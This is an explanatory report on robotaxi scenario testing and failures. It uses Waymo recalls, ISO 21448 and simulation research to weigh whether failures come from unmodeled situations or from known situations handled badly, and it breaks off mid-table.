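# Whether robotaxi failures came from unmodeled scenarios or from known scenarios handled badly

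## How robotaxis are tested against scenarios and how their failures are reported

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi. Before a company puts one into service, its engineers run the driving software through thousands of simulated scenarios, each a description of something that could happen on the road. Robotaxis that pass these tests still sometimes fail in traffic. The failure may occur in a situation the engineers never described, or in one they described but the vehicle handled badly anyway.

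Two failures at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show the contrast. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a situation that a test engineer might never think of. In December 2023, two Waymo vehicles in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a situation that every driving student learns about. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo vehicles that had stopped for a school bus drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

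An *unmodeled situation* is one that the developer neither included in its test scenarios nor provided for in the design. A *known situation handled badly* is one that the developer had modeled or identified, but in which the vehicle still acted wrongly. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the tests work and what companies disclose after a failure.

### How the vehicle drives, and where

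An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of a robotaxi's driving within set limits. It works in four steps, which it repeats many times a second. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed for the vehicle based on those estimates, and action is the steering and braking that follow the plan.

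The order of these steps is a simplification, because the software modules run independently, each at its own pace, as Kusano, Beatty and colleagues explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) mentions a "damage score" that perception assigns to an object, so a judgment about danger enters before any planning starts. An early error carries through to the later steps. Waymo attributed the pickup collisions to a wrong prediction of where the truck would go.

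A system's set limits are its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends it to drive. Kusano and colleagues compared two of Waymo's domains. The one around Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, included tunnels, roundabouts and roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. The one for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix only included roads with speed limits up to 30 mph and excluded tunnels and roundabouts, but it added light rail crossings.

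A developer can redraw the domain within a day. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle slowed but did not stop for a flooded road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the company used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its fleet away from places and times where such flooding was more likely, while it worked on a permanent remedy. The domain determines what the tests have to cover, and changing it lets a company avoid hazards its vehicles cannot yet handle.

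### Building the catalog

A developer's collection of scenarios is its scenario catalog. The Waymo catalog that Kusano and colleagues describe is used only to check whether the vehicle avoids a crash when another road user does something surprising. Waymo examines sensor failures and other internal faults by other methods.

The work starts with expert analysis. Waymo's engineers wrote a small description language with slots for the type of road user, its start and end points, the traffic signals, the road features and the maneuver, and they combined the slots systematically. They dropped combinations that the domain excludes or that cannot produce a conflict, such as two cars that approach from opposite directions and both turn right. They also added "salient factors", such as a steep hill, a low sun or an object that blocks the view.

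Waymo next checked the list against records of human crashes. National databases built from police reports show which kinds of crash occur but contain little detail about the seconds before impact, so Waymo also used dashcam footage and studies of ordinary drivers in cars fitted with recording equipment.

The third source is Waymo's own driving logs, which were important when the company moved from suburban Chandler to San Francisco. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second window were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. So the engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the vehicle's path, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final catalog for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix had over 13,000 scenarios.

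Waymo then tested the catalog against 419 events from test drives in which a human had taken over from the software and a simulation of what followed showed a collision. The catalog had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25 percent, so the engineers wrote new ones. Of those 106 events, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways. The 25 percent does not describe ordinary driving, because the sample included only events that led to a collision in simulation. Still, it is one of the few published figures for how much a large catalog was missing shortly before launch.

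Other developers and researchers mix these sources differently. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and found that most approaches use recorded driving data. The rest use expert rules, combine small building blocks, search for difficult cases with an optimization algorithm or, rarely, pick values at random.

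### One maneuver at three levels of description

Cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves into the space just ahead, are a standard test. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix and includes one collision in which the Waymo vehicle rear-ended another. That collision, which was simulated, began when a car cut in and immediately braked.

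*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels for describing a maneuver, which Waymo also uses. A *functional scenario* describes the maneuver in words: "The robotaxi drives in the right lane of a two-lane street, and a slower car from the left lane moves in ahead of it." A *logical scenario* turns the words into parameters with ranges, and it can add probabilities or conditions that link one range to another. A *concrete scenario* fixes one value for each parameter and is the only kind that can run as a test.

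| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi's speed | 8 to 13 m/s | 13 m/s (29 mph) |
| Other car's speed | 4 to 13 m/s, and below the robotaxi's | 7 m/s (16 mph) |
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 30 m | 8 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 1 to 4 s | 2 s |

In this case the robotaxi closes on the other car at 6 m/s, so without braking it makes contact after 1.3 seconds. If it starts to brake after half a second, it has 5 meters left and must decelerate at 3.6 m/s² to match the other car's speed. That is firm but ordinary braking, so it passes the test easily. If it starts after a full second, it has 2 meters left and needs 9 m/s², about the most that tires can deliver on dry asphalt, so it will probably crash.

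The table also shows why nobody tests every combination. With steps of 1 m/s for the speeds, 1 meter for the gap and half a second for the lane change, this one logical scenario yields 39 × 26 × 7 = 7,098 concrete ones. That is more than half the size of Waymo's catalog, and it leaves out rain, darkness, parked cars and the shape of the other vehicle. Engineers call this rapid growth in combinations "parameter explosion". According to Kusano and colleagues, Waymo picks representative cases from many kinds of conflict and accepts that most combinations within each kind go untested.

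### Running a test and scoring it

The simulator needs sensor data to run the cut-in. In 2022 Waymo mostly recorded this data on a closed track with real cars, and its engineers could then change the other car's position or speed in the recording to make the encounter more dangerous. Where a track test would be too risky or impractical, they generated the data artificially. The simulator feeds the data to the same perception, prediction and planning software that runs on the road, calculates how the vehicle would move in response, and adds realistic computing delays. Before each launch, Waymo checks the simulator by restaging about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins and confirming that the simulator produces at least as many collisions as the track tests.

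Artificial data has since become far more flexible. Waymo (2026) presented a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data from a written prompt, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. A scenario no longer has to resemble anything the fleet has recorded, but an engineer using written prompts still has to think of it first.

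Waymo scores each scenario on whether the vehicles touched and how likely a serious injury was. It counts a crash between two vehicles as a serious injury event when its injury model puts that probability at 5 percent or more. For a child on foot, the threshold is 1.5 percent. The engineers run the same cut-in with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the conflict, then compare the totals. To pass, the software must do at least as well as this model on both collisions and serious injury events, within each of 35 groups of related scenarios and overall for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The software can therefore do worse than the model in an individual cut-in and still pass the group.

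Passing tests of this kind does not show how often the vehicle will crash. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes making such an estimate by multiplying, for each scenario, the probability of a crash by its severity and by how often the scenario occurs, then adding up the products over the whole operational design domain. Waymo does not weight its collision avoidance scenarios by how often they occur.

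Developers use the results when deciding on a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes that decision at Waymo as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after all testing and fixes. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) refers to twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before safety-relevant software updates and expansions, so scenario tests are one of several inputs. Many developers set out their reasoning in a safety case. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023) divides a safety case into a goal, an argument and the evidence for it.

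The coverage argument is that a vehicle is safe enough to drive in its operational design domain because it has passed scenario tests that cover the situations it will meet there. Coverage means the share of expected situations that the tests represent, by some stated measure.

### What companies and investigators publish after a failure

Most of the public detail about robotaxi failures comes from recall reports. When a manufacturer decides that its product has a safety defect, it writes a "Part 573" report and files it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA acknowledges the report and publishes the information. In its letter to Waymo, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*, NHTSA asks the company to check the details against its own records. For a robotaxi, the "recall" is usually a software update that the fleet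 has already received.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect unanswered in six reports filed between February 2024 and July 2026, the last of them Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on freeway construction zones. The field reads "NR", for "not reported", in the three older reports and is blank in the three newer ones. The school bus report does give a fairly full account of the mechanism under the description of the defect, and Waymo (2024) explained the pickup collisions in a blog post. Waymo does not disclose in any of the six reports whether it had a matching scenario in its tests, or how the software scored on it.

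The regulator sometimes prompts the company to act. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA opened an evaluation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions with chains or gates. Waymo told the agency about nine more, and a year later Waymo decided on a recall. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in response to media reports, according to the agency's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

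Crash reports are the second kind of evidence, and companies write these too. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required them to report crashes that involve an automated driving system, and NHTSA publishes the data. A company can claim confidentiality for the narrative and for whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, two of the most useful entries for sorting failures. The reports do not give the miles driven, so they provide crash counts but not crash rates. The order also does not cover failures without a crash, such as Waymo vehicles' behavior around school buses, from which the company reported no collisions.

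The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of NHTSA, investigates a small number of crashes in depth. Its own staff write the reports, with access to company records and employees, and the board states a probable cause. The best known of these reports covers the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Such reports can come close to establishing what the designers had planned for, but the board investigates too few crashes to show how often each kind of failure occurs.

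No developer publishes its full scenario catalog. Kusano and colleagues printed a handful of Waymo's 13,000 scenarios and noted that the list was not comprehensive. Outsiders have to infer from the wording of the recall report, and from what the engineers changed afterwards, whether Waymo had ever simulated a pickup truck being towed at an angle.

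## What makes a driving situation unknown

Even if Waymo published its whole catalog and one scenario had a tow truck pulling a car, people could still disagree about whether the pickup in Phoenix was a known situation. The engineers would have thought of a tow truck, but perhaps not of a pickup moving backwards and at an angle. To settle the disagreement, people would have to agree on who must know about a situation before it counts as known, and on how closely a scenario has to match it.

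### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a car industry standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and it traces these dangers to two kinds of "functional insufficiency". An insufficiency of specification is a gap or error in what the engineers asked the system to do. ISO's example is a specification that leaves out an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Neither does any harm until something on the road, called a "triggering condition", activates it.

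Incomplete specifications correspond only roughly to unmodeled situations, and technical limits to known situations handled badly, because either kind of insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life, according to ISO. For example, engineers may specify that the vehicle must stop for pedestrians, and test that it does, without knowing that its camera fails to detect them against a low sun.

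ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they cause hazardous behavior in the vehicle. The goals in the table follow the summary in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024).

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: evaluate the risk and change the design until it is acceptable | Area 1: the vehicle copes |
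| Unknown | Area 3: show through testing that the risk is acceptably low | Area 4: the vehicle would cope, though nobody has checked |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the vehicle as well as the road. A flooded street is hazardous for a robotaxi that drives into it but harmless for one that stops. A software update can therefore make a hazardous scenario harmless, and a bad update can make it hazardous again.

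Area 3 is the difficult one. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the developer has to show, with enough confidence, that the remaining risk in this area meets its criteria for acceptable risk. Engineers can list known scenarios and evaluate the risk of each, but they can't list unknown ones, so the evidence has to be statistical. One of ISO's examples of a target is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behavior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that ISO also requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field after release.

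ISO leaves much of the method open, so two developers could follow the standard and measure different things. Birkemeyer and colleagues counted 16 suggested ways to evaluate residual risk, but found no metric for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios, or for how completely a set of scenarios covers the operational design domain.

ISO also cautions that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk. Suppose a robotaxi has 1,000 unknown hazardous scenarios, each of which occurs once in 100 million hours of driving. Together they cause one dangerous event every 100,000 hours. Suppose it also has one known hazardous scenario that occurs every 100 hours, and the vehicle handles it wrongly one time in a hundred. That scenario causes a dangerous event every 10,000 hours, ten times as often as all the unknown ones combined. Finding and fixing 500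 of the unknown scenarios would halve area 3 but prevent less than 5 percent of the dangerous events. The comparison could go the other way, for instance if the unknown scenarios were more numerous or led to worse injuries.

### Unknown to whom

ISO's table has one row for everything unknown, but people use the word in at least five senses when they discuss robotaxi failures. The same situation can be unknown in some of these senses and known in others. In an invented example, two glaziers carry a large mirror across a street, and an approaching robotaxi, whose sensors pick up a reflection of open road, does not slow down.

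| Sense of "unknown" | Meaning | The mirror |
|---|---|---|
| To people in general | Hardly anyone has seen or heard of such a thing | Known: most people have seen workers carrying glass |
| To the developer's engineers | Nobody at the company has identified it | Known: an engineer once described the problem in a memo |
| To the catalog | No scenario represents it | Unknown: nobody turned the memo into a scenario |
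| To the training data | The examples from which the software learned contain few or none like it | Known: the recordings include several people carrying mirrors |
| To the software at the moment of driving | The software does not recognize what is in front of it | Unknown: it registers an empty lane |

Whether a situation was unmodeled or known but handled badly depends mostly on what the engineers knew and what the catalog contained. The mirror in the memo fits the wording of both definitions, because an engineer had identified it but no scenario or design provision represented it. It makes more sense to count it as known, since the company had the information and could have acted on it. An outsider who never sees the memo would probably count it as unmodeled.

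Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch, the German car parts supplier, found something similar in real driving data in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023). They started with a model of when lidar perception misses an object, which experts had built from conditions they thought important, such as bad weather, reflections and objects that partly hide one another. They then searched recorded drives, mostly on European highways, for scenes in which the misses did not fit the model. The experts could suggest a new cause for 33 of these scenes but not for another 29.

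Some of the new causes were ordinary things that the experts had left out of their model. Heavy traffic came up 20 times, and when Adee and colleagues added traffic density to the model, the number of scenes that did not fit fell by about a quarter. Cars loaded on a trailer came up five times, but the data had no label for them, so the team could not check whether they caused the misses. A situation can be familiar to drivers and appear in the company's own recordings but still be missing from the engineers' model.

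The last sense, what the software recognizes while it drives, concerns the vehicle's performance more than the developer's preparation. ISO describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous" projection of what is there. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) includes a requirement that the vehicle check at all times whether it is in a scenario its developer has tested, or an equivalent one. If it is not, it should fall back to a safe minimum of functions and record what it encountered. The mirror example shows why this check is hard to do. An empty lane is one of the best-tested situations, so software that registers one has no sign that it is in an untested scenario.

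### How finely to describe a situation

Whether an event counts as new depends on how much detail the description includes. A collision with a pickup is new if the description specifies the vehicle, the street and the minute, but familiar if the description is only "an object in the way", which fits nearly every collision. A developer that wants to call a failure unforeseeable can therefore choose a detailed description, while a critic can choose a broad one to call the same failure familiar.

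The problem also arises when nobody is trying to win an argument. Menzel and colleagues observed that experts from different fields use different levels of detail to describe hazardous scenarios. The level of detail also affects published figures. Of the 106 simulated collisions that had no match in Waymo's catalog, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways. If the engineers had matched only on "vehicle pulls out", most of those 46 would presumably have counted as covered, and the gap in the catalog would have looked much smaller.

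One way to decide whether a driving situation is unknown is to ask what the vehicle should do in it. The table starts with a coarse description of a situation and adds one detail in each row.

| Description | Correct response |
|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead | Follow at a safe distance, or pass if there is room |
| A towed vehicle ahead | Treat the tow truck and its load as one long object, and do not rely on the towed vehicle's brake lights |
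| A vehicle towed backwards | The same as for any towed vehicle |
| A vehicle towed backwards with its trailing wheels turned | Leave extra room at the side or do not pass, because the vehicle may swing into the next lane |
| The same vehicle, painted white | No change |

When a vehicle is towed backwards, its front wheels, which steer, trail behind. If they are turned to one side, the vehicle travels at an angle and takes up more of the road.

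This suggests a test for how detailed a description should be. It is detailed enough when one response is right in every situation that fits it. The right response is what a competent driver who also wants to get somewhere would do. If getting somewhere didn't matter, "stop and wait" would suit almost any description. When adding a detail makes no difference, the description may still be too broad, because a further detail could change the right response. In the table, the word "backwards" doesn't change it, but the turned wheels in the next row do.

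By this test, a catalog that contains only "towed vehicle" does not cover a towed vehicle that juts into the next lane, but a catalog that includes a blue vehicle in that position also covers a white one. The test also defines "equivalent" in the requirement that a vehicle check whether it is in a tested scenario or an equivalent one. Two situations are equivalent if the same response is right in both. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) makes a related proposal to label each stretch of a fleet's driving logs with the road conditions at the time and one of 21 behaviors that the vehicle had to perform. Coverage would then depend on which behaviors the fleet had performed and under what conditions, but the labeling remains future work.

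The test ignores what is hard for the software, which is an obvious objection to it. A vehicle towed backwards calls for no new response, but it could easily confuse a prediction module that expects vehicles to travel in the direction they face. If the catalog contains towed vehicles and the robotaxi fails with this one, the test classifies the failure as a known situation handled badly, even if no engineer pictured a pickup moving tail first. That seems right, because the company knew how to drive behind a towed vehicle but didn't know about a weakness in its own software, which in ISO's terms is an unknown performance insufficiency in a known situation.

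The test will not end every dispute, because people can also disagree about the correct response, such as how much extra room is enough. But a driving instructor or a traffic court could help resolve these disagreements, since they are about driving.

### What a developer should have foreseen

An unmodeled situation may be one that nobody could have expected, or one that the engineers would have found if they had looked. Regulators make this distinction with the words "reasonably foreseeable". A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake on the highway, bars the active system from causing collisions "that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation ties "preventable" to the simulated performance of a skilled and attentive human driver, but gives no number for "foreseeable".

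At TNO, a Dutch research organization, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, proposed one. They call a scenario reasonably foreseeable if the likelihood of meeting it in real driving is above a chosen threshold. The calculation starts with exposure, the expected number of encounters per hour with a category of scenario, such as cut-ins:

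E[n] = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + …

P(1) is the probability of meeting exactly one cut-in during an hour of driving, P(2) is the probability of meeting exactly two, and so on. If the probability of one cut-in is 0.5, the probability of two is 0.2, and there are otherwise none, the exposure is (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.2) = 0.9 cut-ins per hour.

In practice the exposure comes from counting. De Gelder and Op den Camp used recordings of 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50-kilometer route six times. In 63 hours of driving they found 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. They then looked for a range of gaps and speeds wide enough that cut-ins outside it turn up no more often than the threshold allows:

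E[n] × (1 − share of cut-ins inside the range) = threshold

With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, or one cut-in outside the range every ten hours, the share of cut-ins inside it has to be 1 − 0.1/4.71 = 0.979. One range that meets this condition covers cut-ins where the gap is at least 3.14 meters and the cutting-in car is at least 70 percent as fast as the other vehicle. With a threshold of 0.01 per hour, the minimum gap shrinks to 0.9 meters and the minimum speed to 10 percent.

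In the earlier test example, a robotaxi was traveling at 13 m/s when another car cut in 8 meters ahead at 7 m/s, which is 54 percent of the robotaxi's speed. Whether this cut-in counts as reasonably foreseeable depends on the threshold chosen. It falls outside the foreseeable range at a threshold of 0.1 per hour but inside it at 0.01 per hour.

Even the stricter threshold, 0.01 per hour, is very loose for a robotaxi fleet. If 1,000 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, 100 cut-ins a day would fall outside the range. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that a large deployment may need a much lower threshold, but they estimate that the hours of data required are roughly one divided by the threshold. A threshold of one in a million hours would take about a million hours of recordings, from roads and weather that match the operational design domain. The equation also usually has several solutions.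 An analyst can narrow the range of gaps and widen the range of speeds, so whether a particular cut-in counts as foreseeable may depend on the analyst's choice.

More fundamentally, the method works only within a category that someone has already defined. It can estimate how abrupt a cut-in to expect, but it cannot reveal that pickups are sometimes towed backwards. De Gelder and Op den Camp leave the search for all foreseeable scenarios, across every category, to future work. Estimating how much remains unseen is a separate statistical problem that matters for the coverage argument.

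Foreseeable and known are therefore different things. A developer can know about a situation too rare to meet any sensible threshold for foreseeability, perhaps because one of its vehicles once encountered it. It can also fail to model a situation that occurs every week. A resulting failure would still count as unmodeled, but the developer could hardly blame bad luck.

### Koopman's definition of an edge case

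When a robotaxi fails, its defenders often call the situation an "edge case", a term that usually suggests something rare. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) similarly defines edge cases as statistical outliers that rarely occur in normal operation and lie on the boundaries of the operational design domain.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, defines edge cases in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) as things that the training data under-represent or lack altogether, even if those things are common. If a company trains its software only on routes that avoid construction zones, a worker in a high-visibility vest is an edge case for its vehicles. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither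 rain nor construction zones. Koopman concludes that a vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, unless its equipment was defective.

Koopman also points out that everything in an edge case can be familiar. Any good set of training data will include stop signs, poles and pedestrians. If the pole stands in the ground and a pedestrian rests a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow". In another of his examples, Koopman saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He slowed down because something looked odd, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs. It was straining against a cable leash that he could not see, and driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash.

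*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) makes the same distinction for ISO's unknown scenarios, which can come from an unknown factor or from an unknown combination of known factors. Combinations are a serious problem for a catalog because fifty ordinary elements form 19,600 groups of three, most of which call for no special behavior. The test based on the correct response helps pick out the ones that do. A hand on a fixed pole and a hand holding up a sign need separate scenarios because they require different driving, while a stop sign next to a red car and one next to a green car can share a scenario.

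Koopman's definition is useful to people who train driving models because it helps them look for what their data lack, regardless of what people find strange. It also means they can't excuse a failure by saying the situation was rare. Koopman adds that risk matters more than frequency, so a rare event that could kill someone still needs a response.

The definition is much less useful for working out why a robotaxi failed. If every mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case, the term cannot distinguish one such mistake from another. The towed pickup and the stopped school buses both qualify, even though the pickup was an odd sight and driving manuals cover stopped school buses. The pedestrian in yellow also qualifies, but the response test would classify that case as a known situation handled badly, because a raincoat does not change how a driver should respond to a person in the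 road. The definition also assumes that the cause lies in the training data, but a vehicle can fail because of a map error or a badly chosen hand-written rule, which more training examples would not correct.

Koopman expects some readers to object, and he thinks their objections are about whether better training is possible. He accepts that training on an edge case may fail to fix it, and suspects this is related to software that learns the whole driving task end to end. That concession weakens the definition, because if a vehicle keeps passing stopped school buses after its developer has trained it on many more of them, a shortage of examples is no longer a convincing explanation.

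## How a scenario in the catalog can still fail on the road

Cut-ins are among the most familiar driving situations, yet a robotaxi can pass every cut-in test its developer runs and still hit a car that moves in ahead of it. After the developer writes the scenario down, something can still go wrong when they choose a range of values, pick tests from that range, simulate the tests, score them, add up the scores, decide whether to release the software, or later change it.

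### Choosing the tests

The cut-in scenario described earlier had gaps of 5 to 30 meters, but by de Gelder and Op den Camp's method, a gap of about 3 meters can be reasonably foreseeable. If the robotaxi is traveling at 13 m/s and the other car at 7 m/s, a 3-meter gap closes in half a second. A developer whose parameter range starts at 5 meters doesn't test how its software responds to that cut-in.

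Engineers can also test a wide enough range but run too few tests within it. That one scenario had 7,098 combinations of speeds, gaps and lane-change times. Suppose the software brakes too late in 1 percent of them, and the engineers pick combinations at random. With 20 tests, the chance that they miss the problem is 0.99^20, or 82 percent. They need about 300 tests to bring that down to 5 percent, and the catalog has thousands of other scenarios.

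Engineers can find more failures per test with a search algorithm that runs a few tests, keeps the ones that came closest to a crash and varies them. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) searched for dangerous cut-ins this way, varying the vehicle's speed, the distance at which the other car starts to move over, how long the move takes and the difference in speed between the two. With such a search, however, the share of tests that fail no longer indicates how often the vehicle would fail in traffic.

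### How well simulation predicts the road

A simulated cut-in is useful only if the software reacts to it as it would to a real one. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners from several companies said that simulators reproduce reflections, shadows and materials poorly, and that simplified scenes may leave out objects that matter on the road. One added that a driving model tested in simulation can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer.

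A simulator creates "false confidence" when the software passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a "false alarm" when the software fails only in simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, ask researchers to report both kinds of error, using the same tests in simulation and in reality. Few of the 235 studies they reviewed came close to doing this. While 107 studies compared sensor data or perception, 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and 8 of those reported pass rates or how often a human had to take over. Researchers therefore know much more about how realistic simulated sensor data are than about whether software that passes or fails in simulation would do the same on the road.

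*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most favorable recent figures on how closely simulation matches real driving. The team, from NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, took 138 intersection events and 75 curved-road events from real drives, rebuilt them in a simulator and ran the same driving software there. They compared how close the vehicle came to another vehicle and how far it strayed from the center of its lane. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both measures, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and reached 0.995 for the closest distance at intersections. With a correlation that high, 138 real events and 781 simulated ones give as precise an estimate of the average as 807 real events would.

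However, these are averages, and Luo and colleagues stress that rare, severe outcomes need separate work. A simulator can be accurate about hundreds of uneventful turns but still miss the one that ends in a crash. The correlation also has to be measured separately for each system. When the team compared simulated and real runs of a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) studied failures directly in a smaller experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. They tested a modular system, which detects obstacles with a depth sensor and then plans a path, and an end-to-end system, in which one neural network turns camera images into driving commands. They also tried "mixed reality",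 in which the real car drives while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data.

| System and track | Failures with the real car | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
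| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator gave false confidence in two of these rows and false alarms in another. It was right where the driving was easy. To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the failures disappeared. The fault was in perception rather than planning, and the simulator had hidden it by supplying sensor data that were too clean. The samples are small, though, and a difference as large as 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would arise by chance about one time in 13. The tests also used a toy-sized car in a laboratory, where conditions differ greatly from those a robotaxi faces in San Francisco.

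Sorokin and colleagues had far more runs, but they compared simulators with each other rather than with the road. Their simpler simulators used simplified vehicle motion and gave the driving software ready-made information about its surroundings, while the detailed ones modeled vehicle physics more closely. They ran 592 scenarios in both kinds. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 percent for another, but nearly all of the matches were passes. Only 1.7 percent of scenarios ended in failure in both kinds of simulator.

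When the two simulators' results differed, the simpler one had usually missed a failure. During the later searches, the team took a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In an emergency-braking scenario 20 percent of them failed, and in a highway lane-change scenario 16 percent did. The simpler simulator did even worse on cut-ins, where six searches of at least 600 tests each led to no failures that the detailed one confirmed. The same search in the detailed simulator found between 59 and 182 failures each time, with about half as many tests.

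Running several simulators helps mainly with false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as a real defect if it occurs in all three of its simulators, and as invalid if it occurs in only some of them. This keeps engineers from investigating simulator glitches, but it cannot reveal a failure that all three miss, and it could discard a real one that only the most realistic simulator reproduces. Waymo's track checks guard more directly against false confidence, but they restage only about 70 scenarios, so nearly all of the catalog has no physical comparison.

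### What counts as a pass

Even in an accurate simulation, a test that checks only for contact can pass a robotaxi that drives badly. For example, the robotaxi might avoid a car that cuts in by swerving over a solid line into an empty bike lane. The test would record a pass, even though the robotaxi broke a traffic rule and would have hit a cyclist had one been there. Waymo's collision avoidance tests score contact and likely injury, so a different test has to catch broken traffic rules.

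Whether a vehicle passes a scenario also depends on the threshold for failure. Sorokin and colleagues counted a cut-in as a failure if the time to collision fell below half a second. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so at a closing speed of 6 m/s the limit is a gap of 3 meters. A vehicle that gets within 3.5 meters at that speed passes, even though its passengers might consider that a failure. For the highway lane change, the team also counted a run as a failure if the vehicle ended up more than 2 meters from its goal, so software that just stopped would not pass.

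Developers have a lot of freedom in how they judge a scenario test. In 2023, Cieslik and colleagues found no consensus on a set of metrics for the safety of automated driving. Two companies could run the same cut-in test, get the same result, and record different verdicts.

### Ten failures among 10,000 tests

Even when every test is scored correctly, the overall pass rate can hide frequent failures in one class of scenario. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 simulated tests, 20 of which involve another car cutting in and immediately braking. The software fails 10 of these 20 and passes everything else. Its pass rate is 50 percent for this class but 9,990 / 10,000 = 99.9 percent overall. If the developer requires an overall pass rate of at least 99 percent, it releases this version.

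The class counts for 0.2 percent of the total because the engineers wrote 20 tests for it, which has little to do with how much danger it poses. A better weight would be exposure times severity. Exposure here is the class's share of all the conflicts the fleet meets on the road, and severity is how harmful a failure is compared with a failure in the other classes. The overall result is then a weighted average:

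weighted pass rate = sum of (exposure × severity × pass rate) / sum of (exposure × severity)

If the class makes up 1 percent of conflicts and its failures are five times as harmful as the rest, this gives

(0.01 × 5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1 × 1) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1) = 1.015 / 1.04 = 97.6 percent

and the developer has to hold the release.

| How the developer counts | Weight of the class | Overall pass rate | Decision at 99 percent |
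|---|---|---|---|
| Every test equally | 0.2% | 99.9% | Release |
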